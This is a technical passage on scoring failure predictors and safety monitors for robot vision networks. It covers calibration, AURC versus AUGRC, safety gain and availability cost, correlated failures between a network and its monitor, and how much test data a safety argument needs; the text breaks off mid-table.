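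## Scoring a failure predictor: ranking, calibration and what a control loop needs

An alarm with a threshold needs a failure predictor that ranks failures above acceptable outputs. A calculation such as the expected-loss rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A predictor can have either property without the other.

### Perfect ranking with wrong probabilities, and the reverse

Suppose 100 of 1,000 frames are failures. Predictor A gives every failure a failure probability of 60% and every acceptable output a probability of 40%. Its area under the ROC curve is 1, and a threshold of 50% separates the two groups. But its probabilities are poorly calibrated, because all of the frames at 60% fail and none at 40% do. Predictor B gives every frame a probability of 10%. This matches the overall failure rate, so B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for separating failures from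 acceptable outputs.

If a collision is three times as bad as a needless stop, the expected-loss rule stops the robot whenever the failure probability is above 25%. The robot would stop on every frame with predictor A and never with predictor B.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by predicted probability, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and calculate

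ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |p_b − f_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number, p_b is the average predicted probability in the bin and f_b is the share that failed. Predictor A has an ECE of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40, and predictor B has an ECE of 0. A low ECE means little when failures are rare. If 1% of frames are failures, a predictor that always outputs 0% has an ECE of only 0.01.

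Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's final scores by a constant T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that gives the best log likelihood on held-out labelled images. For a yes-or-no failure predictor, this means dividing the logarithm of the odds by T. With T = 2, an overconfident 98% becomes 87.5%. Predictor A is underconfident, and T = 0.1 changes its 60% and 40% to 98.3% and 1.7%. No value of T can separate frames that predictor B scores the same.

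Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that engineers who only want an alarm can skip this repair and set the threshold directly on held-out data. But rounding can degrade the ranking. When they computed a vision transformer's softmax confidence with 64-bit numbers, the area under the ROC curve for detecting its errors on CIFAR-10 was 0.949. It fell to 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers, because many high confidences were rounded to exactly 1 and became ties. This matters for robots because they often run their networks at low precision to save time.

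Calibrated probabilities can look surprisingly low. If a predictor catches 90% of failures, raises false alarms on 5% of acceptable outputs and works where 1% of outputs are failures, the share of its alarms that are real is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 15%.

If this predictor were calibrated, the failure probabilities it assigned to its alarms would therefore average 15%. For the same reason, engineers have to correct a predictor trained on too many synthetic failures. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

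### Risk against the fraction answered

A robot that rejects its least certain outputs makes fewer mistakes with the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC) summarises performance across all rejection thresholds, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it as the main score for failure detection because it reflects both the network's accuracy and the ranking of its errors.

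Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers found a flaw in it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that AURC depends too heavily on a few failures with very high confidence. If N outputs are sorted from most to least confident, a failure in position r adds

(1/N) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N)

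to the area. With 100 outputs, a failure adds 0.052 in first position but only 0.007 in position 50. Their corrected version, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted failures by all outputs instead of only the accepted ones. A failure then adds (N − r + 1)/N², which is 0.010 in first position and 0.005 in position 50. For a network with accuracy a and an area A under the ROC curve,

AUGRC = (1 − A) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

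Better accuracy or better ranking always lowers this value, but does not always lower AURC. The table compares two invented systems on 100 outputs each.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the failures | 1, 98, 99, 100 | 70 to 74 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AURC | 0.052 | 0.017 |
| AUGRC | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Failures among the 50 most confident outputs | 1 | 0 |
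| Failures among the 90 most confident outputs | 1 | 5 |

System C is more accurate and ranks its failures better, yet its AURC is three times as high. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, where a few confident failures reversed the order of two methods. Many of those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC can also magnify the effect of bad labels. When the team replaced AURC with AUGRC in a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

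The corrected score isn't enough to choose a system for a particular robot, because the safer choice depends on how many outputs the robot can reject. System D is safer if the robot can reject half of its outputs, and system C is safer if it has to accept 90% of them. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods in general, and recommend a separate test at the chosen threshold for a particular application.

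### Sparsification error for depth

Depth networks have errors of different sizes, so researchers often use a related measure, the sparsification error. It builds on the test that Poggi and colleagues used, in which the most uncertain pixels are removed first, and compares the result with the ideal order of removal:

SE(f) = E(f) − E*(f),

where f is the fraction removed, E(f) is the average remaining error in the order of predicted uncertainty and E*(f) is the average in the ideal order.

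Suppose five pixels have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0 m. Removing the worst pixel leaves an average error of 0.25 m. If the network is most uncertain about the pixel with the 0.4 m error, removing that pixel instead leaves an average of 1.15 m, so the sparsification error at 20% is 0.90 m. Papers usually plot this difference against the fraction of pixels removed and report the area under the curve. Doubling every depth error would double the area even if the pixels stayed in the same order, so a larger area can mean only that the depth network is less accurate.

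### Newer scores against softmax confidence

Jaeger and colleagues tested whether newer confidence scores detect a classifier's failures better than its maximum softmax probability. They used six image datasets and several kinds of change, including corrupted images, new varieties of known categories and entirely new categories. None of the newer methods beat the softmax baselines across the realistic range of changes.

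The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the six tests in which the images changed but the categories did not. The scores in the dropout column use softmax outputs averaged over 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The first three scores are for convolutional networks and the last two are for vision transformers, so the two groups are not comparable.

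| Test images | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | Transformer: softmax | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 70.6 | 170 |
| New varieties of object (BREEDS) | 175 | 173 | 176 | 105 | 159 |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 143 | 151 | 132 | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| New varieties of object (CIFAR-100) | 230 | 217 | 232 | 70.0 | 158 |
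| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 289 | 269 | 290 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 9.77 | 16.0 |

ConfidNet beat softmax confidence in two of these six tests, and the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence in all six. Methods for detecting unfamiliar images did best when the test images came from a very different dataset, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. These results use AURC, so they are subject to its flaw, but several of the gaps are very large.

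Later work mostly agrees. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found that methods for detecting unfamiliar images are poorly suited to detecting failures. A benchmark on medical scans, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), illustrates why. Its networks handled some scans from unfamiliar sources well and failed on several from the familiar source. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones, and a benchmark of medical image classifiers found that no score was best in every setting.

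A newer approach adds information to the softmax confidence instead of replacing it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, start from the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer. They remove the 512 directions in which these features vary most, since the softmax confidence already reflects most of what those directions reveal about the class. In what remains, they measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. They convert this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combine them as

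S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

with the weight w chosen on ordinary validation images. By their own account, the combined score matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests on changed images. The improvement can be tiny, though. For two versions of the same vision transformer, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.0042 for the one with the worse softmax ranking and 0.0008 for the other.

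A failure predictor for a classifier should therefore outperform softmax confidence, but that score is not available for depth networks such as GA-Net or for objects that a detector has missed.

### Predictors attached to different networks

A failure predictor can look better because its primary network is worse. Suppose network 1 fails on 50 of 1,000 frames, all difficult to recognise as failures, and its predictor catches 25 of them. Network 2 fails on the same 50 frames and on 150 very dark ones. Its predictor catches the same 25 difficult failures and all 150 dark frames, so it detects 87.5% of its network's failures, compared with 50% for the first predictor.

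| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 200 |
| Failures caught | 25 | 175 |
| Recall | 50% | 87.5% |
| Missed failures | 25 | 25 |

The second predictor has much higher recall, but it misses just as many failures and makes the robot stop for 150 more frames.

The same problem arises when a confidence method changes how the primary network is trained. Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but also found that dropout made the classifier more accurate. AURC combines both effects, and dropout had the better (lower) score on both datasets, with 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100.

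A fair comparison of predictors uses the same frozen primary network and test images for each. To compare complete systems, a team can count missed failures per hour or per kilometre when each system makes the same number of needless stops.

### What a control loop needs

A robot's control loop turns each new perception output into steering and braking, and an alarm helps only if the robot can respond to it. Suppose a delivery robot can tolerate one needless stop every ten minutes, or one in 18,000 frames at 30 frames a second. If each stop is caused by a run of 15 flagged frames, the highest tolerable false alarm rate is 15/18,000, or about 0.08%. Nearly all of the area under the ROC curve comes from higher false alarm rates, so a predictor with an area of 0.95 might catch 10% of failures at this rate while another with an area of 0.91 catches 60%. Yatbaz and colleagues' alarm caught 80%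 of the failing frames with a false alarm rate of 50%, about 600 times this robot's limit.

The miss rate also has to reflect how dangerous each failure is. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 failures is not much use if the five it misses involve pedestrians in the robot's path. Even scores designed for robots, such as Probability-based Detection Quality, can leave out this difference in danger. Sena Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor under every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because the monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another.

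The alarm must also come early enough for the robot to avoid the harm. A car at 60 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 2.9 seconds to stop. If the alarm comes one second before the car would reach a pedestrian, the car still hits them at about 46 km/h, although a test that counts frames would record the failure as caught. A more useful test would count only alarms that came in time. Liu and colleagues' tests of ReAP included a score that rewarded early alarms, but most of the comparisons of vision monitors do not measure warning time.

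Small error rates per frame add up over an episode. With a false alarm rate of 1% and independent frames, the chance of at least one false alarm in 220 frames is 1 − 0.99²²⁰, or 89%. In practice, false alarms come in clusters, so the true figure would be lower, but a team can only measure it by counting how many whole episodes contain a false alarm.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

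Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can include these considerations. Each perception output gets a safety score S and a mission score M, based on what happens to the robot afterwards. Averaged over all test outputs,

- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
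- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

For any monitor, safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the primary network alone. In the simplest version, S is 0 for a missed failure, M is 0 for a false alarm, and both are otherwise 1. Safety gain is then the fraction of all outputs that are caught failures, residual hazard the fraction that are missed failures, and availability cost the fraction that are false alarms.

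The table applies the measures to two invented monitors. The primary network produces 950 acceptable outputs, 40 harmless failures and 10 dangerous ones. In the last three rows, only dangerous failures reduce safety, and an alarm for a harmless failure counts as a needless stop.

| | Monitor E | Monitor F |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless failures caught | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Dangerous failures caught | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
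| False alarms on acceptable outputs | 19 | 19 |
| Safety gain, all failures equal | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Residual hazard, all failures equal | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| Availability cost, all failures equal | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Safety gain, dangerous failures only | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Residual hazard, dangerous failures only | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Availability cost, dangerous failures only | 0.055 | 0.029 |

Monitor E looks twice as good when all failures are equal, but monitor F prevents far more harm and causes fewer needless stops.

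Guerin and colleagues found a similar difference in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the simulated car braked when its detector found a person in a danger zone ahead. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if the detected boxes changed implausibly between frames. The researchers ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing parts of the image.

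| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, per episode | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about 76% of the detector's errors when counted by frame, with little downside. Over whole episodes, however, it prevented only half of the accidents, apparently four of eight, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Some of that time was lost because the car never drove on after a stop, and a car that resumed after a false alarm would lose less. But the simulated car also stopped instantly, so the test did not account for the need for early warning.

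An alarm can even reduce safety when the robot has no safe way to stop. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor could reject zones that contained roads or buildings. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual zones, but about a third when judged on where the drone would land, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with a worse option.

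### The measures applied to a fuzzy monitor

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used the three measures to test a monitor based on fuzzy rules, which allow an image to belong partly to several groups. The monitor grouped road images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and learned in which groups an object detector tended to miss objects. People can read the rules, such as one that marks the detector as unreliable on dark city streets with low visibility. The study compared the monitor with three other trained classifiers and with random alarms on images from BDD100K. It first counted any missed object as a failure, and then counted only dangerous misses, where the detector missed a stopped car ahead.

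| Monitor | Safety gain, any miss | Residual hazard, any miss | Availability cost, any miss | Safety gain, dangerous misses | Residual hazard, dangerous misses | Availability cost, dangerous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
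| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The study's abstract claims that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but its safety gain was the lowest in both tests. Its advantage was that it reduced availability only slightly. The study argues that there was little safety left to gain because it had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable. That is plausible for dangerous misses, since the test images contained only about 11, but not convincing for missed objects in general, since the detector still missed something in roughly 40% of the images.

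The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should have the same sum for every monitor, but in the results for any missed object the sum ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. Either the monitors faced different images or some of the values are wrong, so small differences between monitors mean little. The fuzzy monitor's zero for dangerous misses is easier to interpret. It caught none of them and still reduced availability by 3%, so by these measures the car would have done better without it.

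## Whether the predictor fails on the same inputs as the network

A perception error goes unnoticed only if the primary network is wrong and the failure predictor does not flag the same input. Multiplying two separately measured rates can greatly underestimate how often this happens if the two models have trouble with the same inputs. For example, if the network fails on 1% of inputs and the predictor misses 6% of failures, this method estimates that 0.06% of inputs are missed failures.

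### The chance that both fail

Let f(x) be the chance that the network fails on input x, and m(x) the chance that the predictor would miss that failure. If E is the average over all the inputs the robot meets, then

P(missed failure) = E[f(x) m(x)] = E[f] E[m] + Cov(f, m).

The covariance Cov(f, m) is positive when the predictor tends to miss failures on the inputs where the network fails most often, and zero when the two rates are unrelated. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so in practice x is a type of scene, such as corridors with glass doors, and f(x) is the share of those scenes in which the network fails. The formula assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated within each type of scene. If they are related, its result is usually too low.

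The table shows an invented example in which 10% of inputs are hard for both models.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Network fails | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Predictor would miss the failure | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Missed failures | 0.001% | 5% | 0.50% |

Multiplying the network's average failure rate by the predictor's average miss rate gives 1.09% × 5.9% = 0.064%, but the true rate of missed failures is 0.50%, about eight times as high. The predictor misses 46% of the network's actual failures (0.50/1.09) because nearly all of them are on hard inputs. A miss rate measured on those failures therefore already includes the covariance. Engineers underestimate the rate of missed failures when they measure the predictor on other failures, such as artificial ones spread evenly over all inputs, and multiply the result by the network's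 failure rate.

The covariance can also be negative. If the predictor in the example missed 50% of failures on easy inputs and 1% on hard ones, its average miss rate would be high, at 45%, but only 0.055% of inputs would be missed failures, a ninth as many as before.

Software engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the results vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled what happens when some inputs are more difficult than others. If θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on x, two programs fail together with probability

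E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative if one method does well on inputs where the other does badly.

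Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption on real programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding whether radar reflections came from a threat that called for an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. In a million random tests, six programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some tests eight programs failed at once. Every program failed on fewer than 1% of tests, so if the failures had been independent, eight programs would be expected to fail together less than once in five billion tests. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

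*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews this and later experiments and reports that adding a second, differently developed program still reduces failures by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. If each program failed once in 10,000 uses and their failures were independent, the factor would be 10,000.

### What a strong predictor has to know

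These experiments compare programs that do the same job, but a failure predictor has a different job from the primary network. A thought experiment shows when the predictor also needs information that the network did not use.

Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the lane, and is wrong 5% of the time. A failure predictor catches 80% of these errors and raises false alarms on 1% of the correct answers. The robot could reverse the network's answer at each alarm instead of stopping. It would then be wrong only when the predictor misses an error (1% of all answers) or raises a false alarm (0.95%), so the error rate would fall from 5% to about 2%.

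This would be impossible if the network had already made the best use of everything the predictor can see. For an error rate ε, a recall r and a false alarm rate a, reversing the answers helps if

εr > (1 − ε)a,

which means that more than half of the alarms are correct. In the example, 81% are. If nobody could improve the network's answers with the available information, a predictor that caught 80% of the errors would have to raise false alarms on at least 4.2% of the correct answers (0.05 × 0.8/0.95).

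The predictor's extra information may come from labelled images that the network never saw, from several frames where the network uses one, from another sensor, or from a large model trained on other data. In each case the team could try giving the network the same information, which would leave the predictor less to add. When Besnier and colleagues found that ConfidNet lost its advantage on a more accurate network, they attributed this to the shortage of errors to learn from. Another possible reason is that the more accurate network already used more of the available information.

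Predictors with less accurate alarms may have no information that the network lacks. Suppose a network assigns 70% confidence to "no pedestrian" on 1,000 images taken at dusk and is wrong on 300 of them. A predictor that flags all 1,000 catches the 300 failures, but reversing the network's answers would create 700 errors. Many published alarms have accuracy in this range. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor for missed road users was right about 22% of the time when it raised an alarm. Such a predictor can still be used to slow a robot down, but it may add little information about the network's confident mistakes.

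The reversal argument applies only to yes-or-no questions. With 20 possible labels, even the best possible answer can be wrong more than half the time, so a predictor's alarms can be mostly correct even if it has no information that the network lacks.

### Whether judging an image is easier than interpreting it

Rabiee and Biswas argue that a failure predictor can be much simpler than the primary network because its task is simpler than the full perception problem. They use this to explain why the predictor needs little computation, but it would also be a reason to expect the predictor to work on inputs where the network fails. For example, a model can recognise that an image is overexposed without identifying anything in it.

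A glass door is different because the image does not look degraded. To predict the failure, a model has to detect the frame, the handle or a faint reflection, which is most of what finding the door requires. The argument is therefore convincing for failures with a visible cause, such as glare or blur, but much weaker when the network misinterprets a clear image. Rabiee and Biswas also accept that their predictor, like any learned model, makes mistakes on inputs unlike its training data, so an unfamiliar building can mislead both models at once. They propose that robots keep collecting and labelling data wherever they work, but this helps only after a robot has spent some time in the building.

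Dario and colleagues tested how well monitors of their runway detector work on degraded images. They trained the detector, a small version of YOLO, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. For each runway the detector reports, one monitor checks the values in the detector's last layer and raises an alarm if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. The researchers tested it on 2,212 images of other runways, first unaltered and then with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table gives results for unaltered images and the strongest corruptions, calculated from their reported safety gains and availability costs.

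| Images | Detector wrong | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 20% | 18% |
| Brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% |
| Noise | 82% | 6% | 46% |

On unaltered images, the monitor flagged wrong outputs more than twice as often as correct ones. Under strong defocus blur and noise, it flagged correct outputs more often than wrong ones, so an alarm was evidence that the detector was right. This is probably because the detector often found no runway in these images, which left the monitor with no values to check. Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness to its dependence on the detector, which makes it sensitive to the same disturbances. Under strong brightness changes, however, the monitor caught a larger share of failures than on unaltered images, although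 its false alarm rate tripled.

A second monitor works without the detector, checking whether an image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy are within the usual range for the training images. It caught every failure under strong brightness changes, defocus blur and noise, but only by rejecting every image. On unaltered images, it flagged 20% of wrong outputs and 19% of correct ones, hardly better than chance. With medium-strength frosted blur, it flagged only 16% of wrong outputs and 22% of correct ones. Separating a monitor from the network therefore doesn't guarantee that it will predict the network's errors well.

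A third monitor checks only the aircraft's position and orientation. On unaltered images, the three monitors together caught 48% of failures, close to the 51% expected if they missed failures independently. Dario and colleagues take the combined gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other. However, random alarms would also miss failures independently, and the second and third monitors were only slightly better than random. Together, the three also rejected 39% of correct outputs.

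### When the primary network improves

Retraining a network can change how much its failures overlap with the cases its monitor misses. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using a simulated car driven by a learned controller. A monitor with fixed rules used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. The same formula applies to this monitor, although it was not a failure predictor.

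The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the drives that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
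|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither used the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Engineers who assumed the monitor would keep preventing the same share of crashes would have underestimated the fifth version's accident rate by an average of 39% across all traffic levels.

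The monitor had not changed, but the remaining crashes were harder for it to prevent. Suppose that without the monitor, a controller would cause 80 crashes of a kind that the monitor prevents 90% of the time and 20 of a kind that it prevents 20% of the time. The monitor prevents 76 of the 100 crashes, and 24 still happen. If training eliminates 60 crashes of the first kind, the monitor prevents only 55% of the remaining 40, but the number that still happen falls to 18. Eliminating crashes can't by itself make the car less safe, but training can also add crashes. If it also adds 10 of the second kind, the controller would cause half as many crashes as before without the monitor, but 26 would happen with it, up from 24.

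Retraining often introduces new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks in internet traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. If the final accuracy was exactly 99%, about 1,700 errors remained, and nearly half of them were new. A failure predictor trained on the old network's errors would have had no examples of these mistakes. Rabiee and Biswas expect small updates to leave a network's errors much the same, so they suggest fine-tuning the predictor afterwards instead of retraining it from scratch. A team can check whether this is enough by measuring the predictor's miss rate separately on the new errors.

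Conventional software has a similar problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging can make each program more reliable but also make the programs' failures more alike.

Terrosi and colleagues claim only that a better controller can make a monitored car less safe, not that this is common. Their car was very unsafe, and the five versions of its controller came from one course of training. Even in their experiment, crashes with the monitor in normal traffic fell from 0.228 per km with the first version to 0.125 with the fifth.

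### Making the failures less alike

A team can try to reduce the overlap by giving the two models different designs, training data, training goals or sensors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the effect of such differences on small networks that classified handwritten letters, digits or the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They used the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each network fails with probability p, both fail on a share

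p² + ρp(1 − p)

of inputs. Adding a layer to one network or choosing its starting weights by a different method hardly changed ρ. Training the networks on separate sets of images had a larger effect. The table compares pairs that had all three things in common with pairs that differed in all three. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Images | Networks | Correlation | Each wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
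|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Alike | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | Different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Alike | 0.73 | 28% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs | Different | 0.65 | 34% | 26% | 11% |

The different networks had less correlated errors but were also less accurate, so cases where both failed on the same input were just as common for letters and more common for photographs. A lower correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a pair is safer.

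The errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues divided the images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. In the most confident group, the correlation was at least 0.99, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the least confident group. Some of the confident errors may be mislabelled images, which count against both networks even when both are right, but comparing two networks cannot reveal the rest.

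Changing the training goal helped a little. An added penalty discouraged each network from repeating the other's wrong answers. At a moderate strength, it lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. At the highest strength, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A failure predictor has a different training goal by design, but in Rabiee and Biswas's stereo depth test, one caught only slightly more failures than the ensemble and raised more false alarms.

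Different views of the object had the largest effect. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each of five networks an image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for five networks that all saw the same image of a letter. Each network was wrong on about 25% of the digits on average, and all five were wrong on about 3%. For the letters, each was wrong on about 9%, and all five were wrong on 4%. With different views, at least one other network was therefore right on a much larger share of a typical network's errors. But if the networks' errors on the digits had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.1%.

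These were simple tasks, and the networks were classifiers rather than failure predictors. The views also did not come from physically different sensors. Such sensors could share fewer errors, although a camera and a lidar can both miss a glass door. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor used a different sensor from the controller and still became less effective as the controller improved. Even so, a second sensor is the most promising of these remedies because it can supply information that the camera image lacks.

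When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between two networks' errors makes joint failures much more common. If each network fails on one input in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both fail on one in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, both fail on about one in a million, and with 0.25, on about one in 40,000. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that, in this example, showing the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about 270 million labelled inputs, even if the errors are independent. Showing directly that the networks fail together on fewer than one input in 100 million takes about 300 million, so proving independence first barely reduces the data needed.

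## Bounding missed failures in a safety argument

A safety argument is a set of claims, each with evidence, that together support the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robot that relies on a vision network and a failure predictor, the argument can have four premises:

- While the network's error stays within the tolerance, the controller keeps the robot safe.
- The chance of a failure without an alarm is below a known limit.
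- Alarms come early enough for the robot to respond.
- The response to an alarm is safe.

If all four premises hold, the robot's vision can cause harm only when the predictor misses a failure, so a limit on missed failures is also a limit on harm. This section assumes that the robot can respond safely to an alarm, although Guerin and colleagues' drone sometimes had no good alternative after one. The other premises need evidence.

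### A tolerance the controller can handle

The error tolerance used to label failures has to come from the controller's braking margin. Suppose a delivery robot needs 1.2 m to stop, and its controller starts braking when the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 1.7 m. If the estimate is never more than 0.5 m too large, the robot always starts braking with at least 1.2 m left, so the failure labels need a tolerance of 0.5 m. With Rabiee and Biswas's tolerance of 1.0 m, an estimate 0.8 m too large would count as acceptable, and the robot would start braking with only 0.9 m left. The team can either relabel the failures using the 0.5 m tolerance or make the robot start braking at an estimated distance of 2.2 m.

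Engineers usually derive such limits from a hazard analysis. Sena Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers start with an objective in ordinary language, such as that the robot must not collide with a human, and convert it into a condition the robot can check while running. For a vision network, the condition has to cover every obstacle in the robot's way, including any the network has not reported.

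### How many failures a test needs

The chance of a missed failure is

P(missed failure) = P(failure) × P(miss | failure).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. It holds even if the network and the predictor tend to fail together, as long as engineers measure the miss rate on failures from real operation.

Suppose the predictor catches all n failures in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the failures are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

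m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Independent failures, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Failures in neighbouring frames aren't independent. If 300 failing frames come from 10 episodes, such as 10 glass doors that are each in view for 30 frames, the test supports a limit of about 26%, not 1%. Misses also raise the limit, but by less: one miss among 300 independent failures raises it from 1.0% to 1.6%.

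If one frame in 10,000 fails and the failures come in runs of 20, as in the earlier example, recording 300 separate runs takes about 560 hours. The team has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the primary network.

The failure rate also needs an upper limit. Two separate 95% limits are both correct with a probability of at least 90%, so a team that wants 95% confidence in the product of the limits can use 97.5% for each. A result that looks good per frame can look worse per hour. If one frame in 10,000 is a failure and the predictor misses 1% of failures, one frame in a million is a missed failure, which at 30 frames per second is about one every nine hours of driving.

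### Misses that persist

A single missed frame rarely causes a collision. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that one wrong output seldom leads directly to harm in industrial systems, because engineers design them so that no single fault is enough to cause it. A model that keeps failing is more dangerous, because another part of the system may fail in the meantime.

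An argument that relies on this needs the probability of a run of misses. Suppose harm requires five missed frames in a row during a failure, and the predictor misses 10% of failing frames. The chance that it misses five particular frames depends on how often one miss follows another:

| Chance that the next frame is also missed | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|
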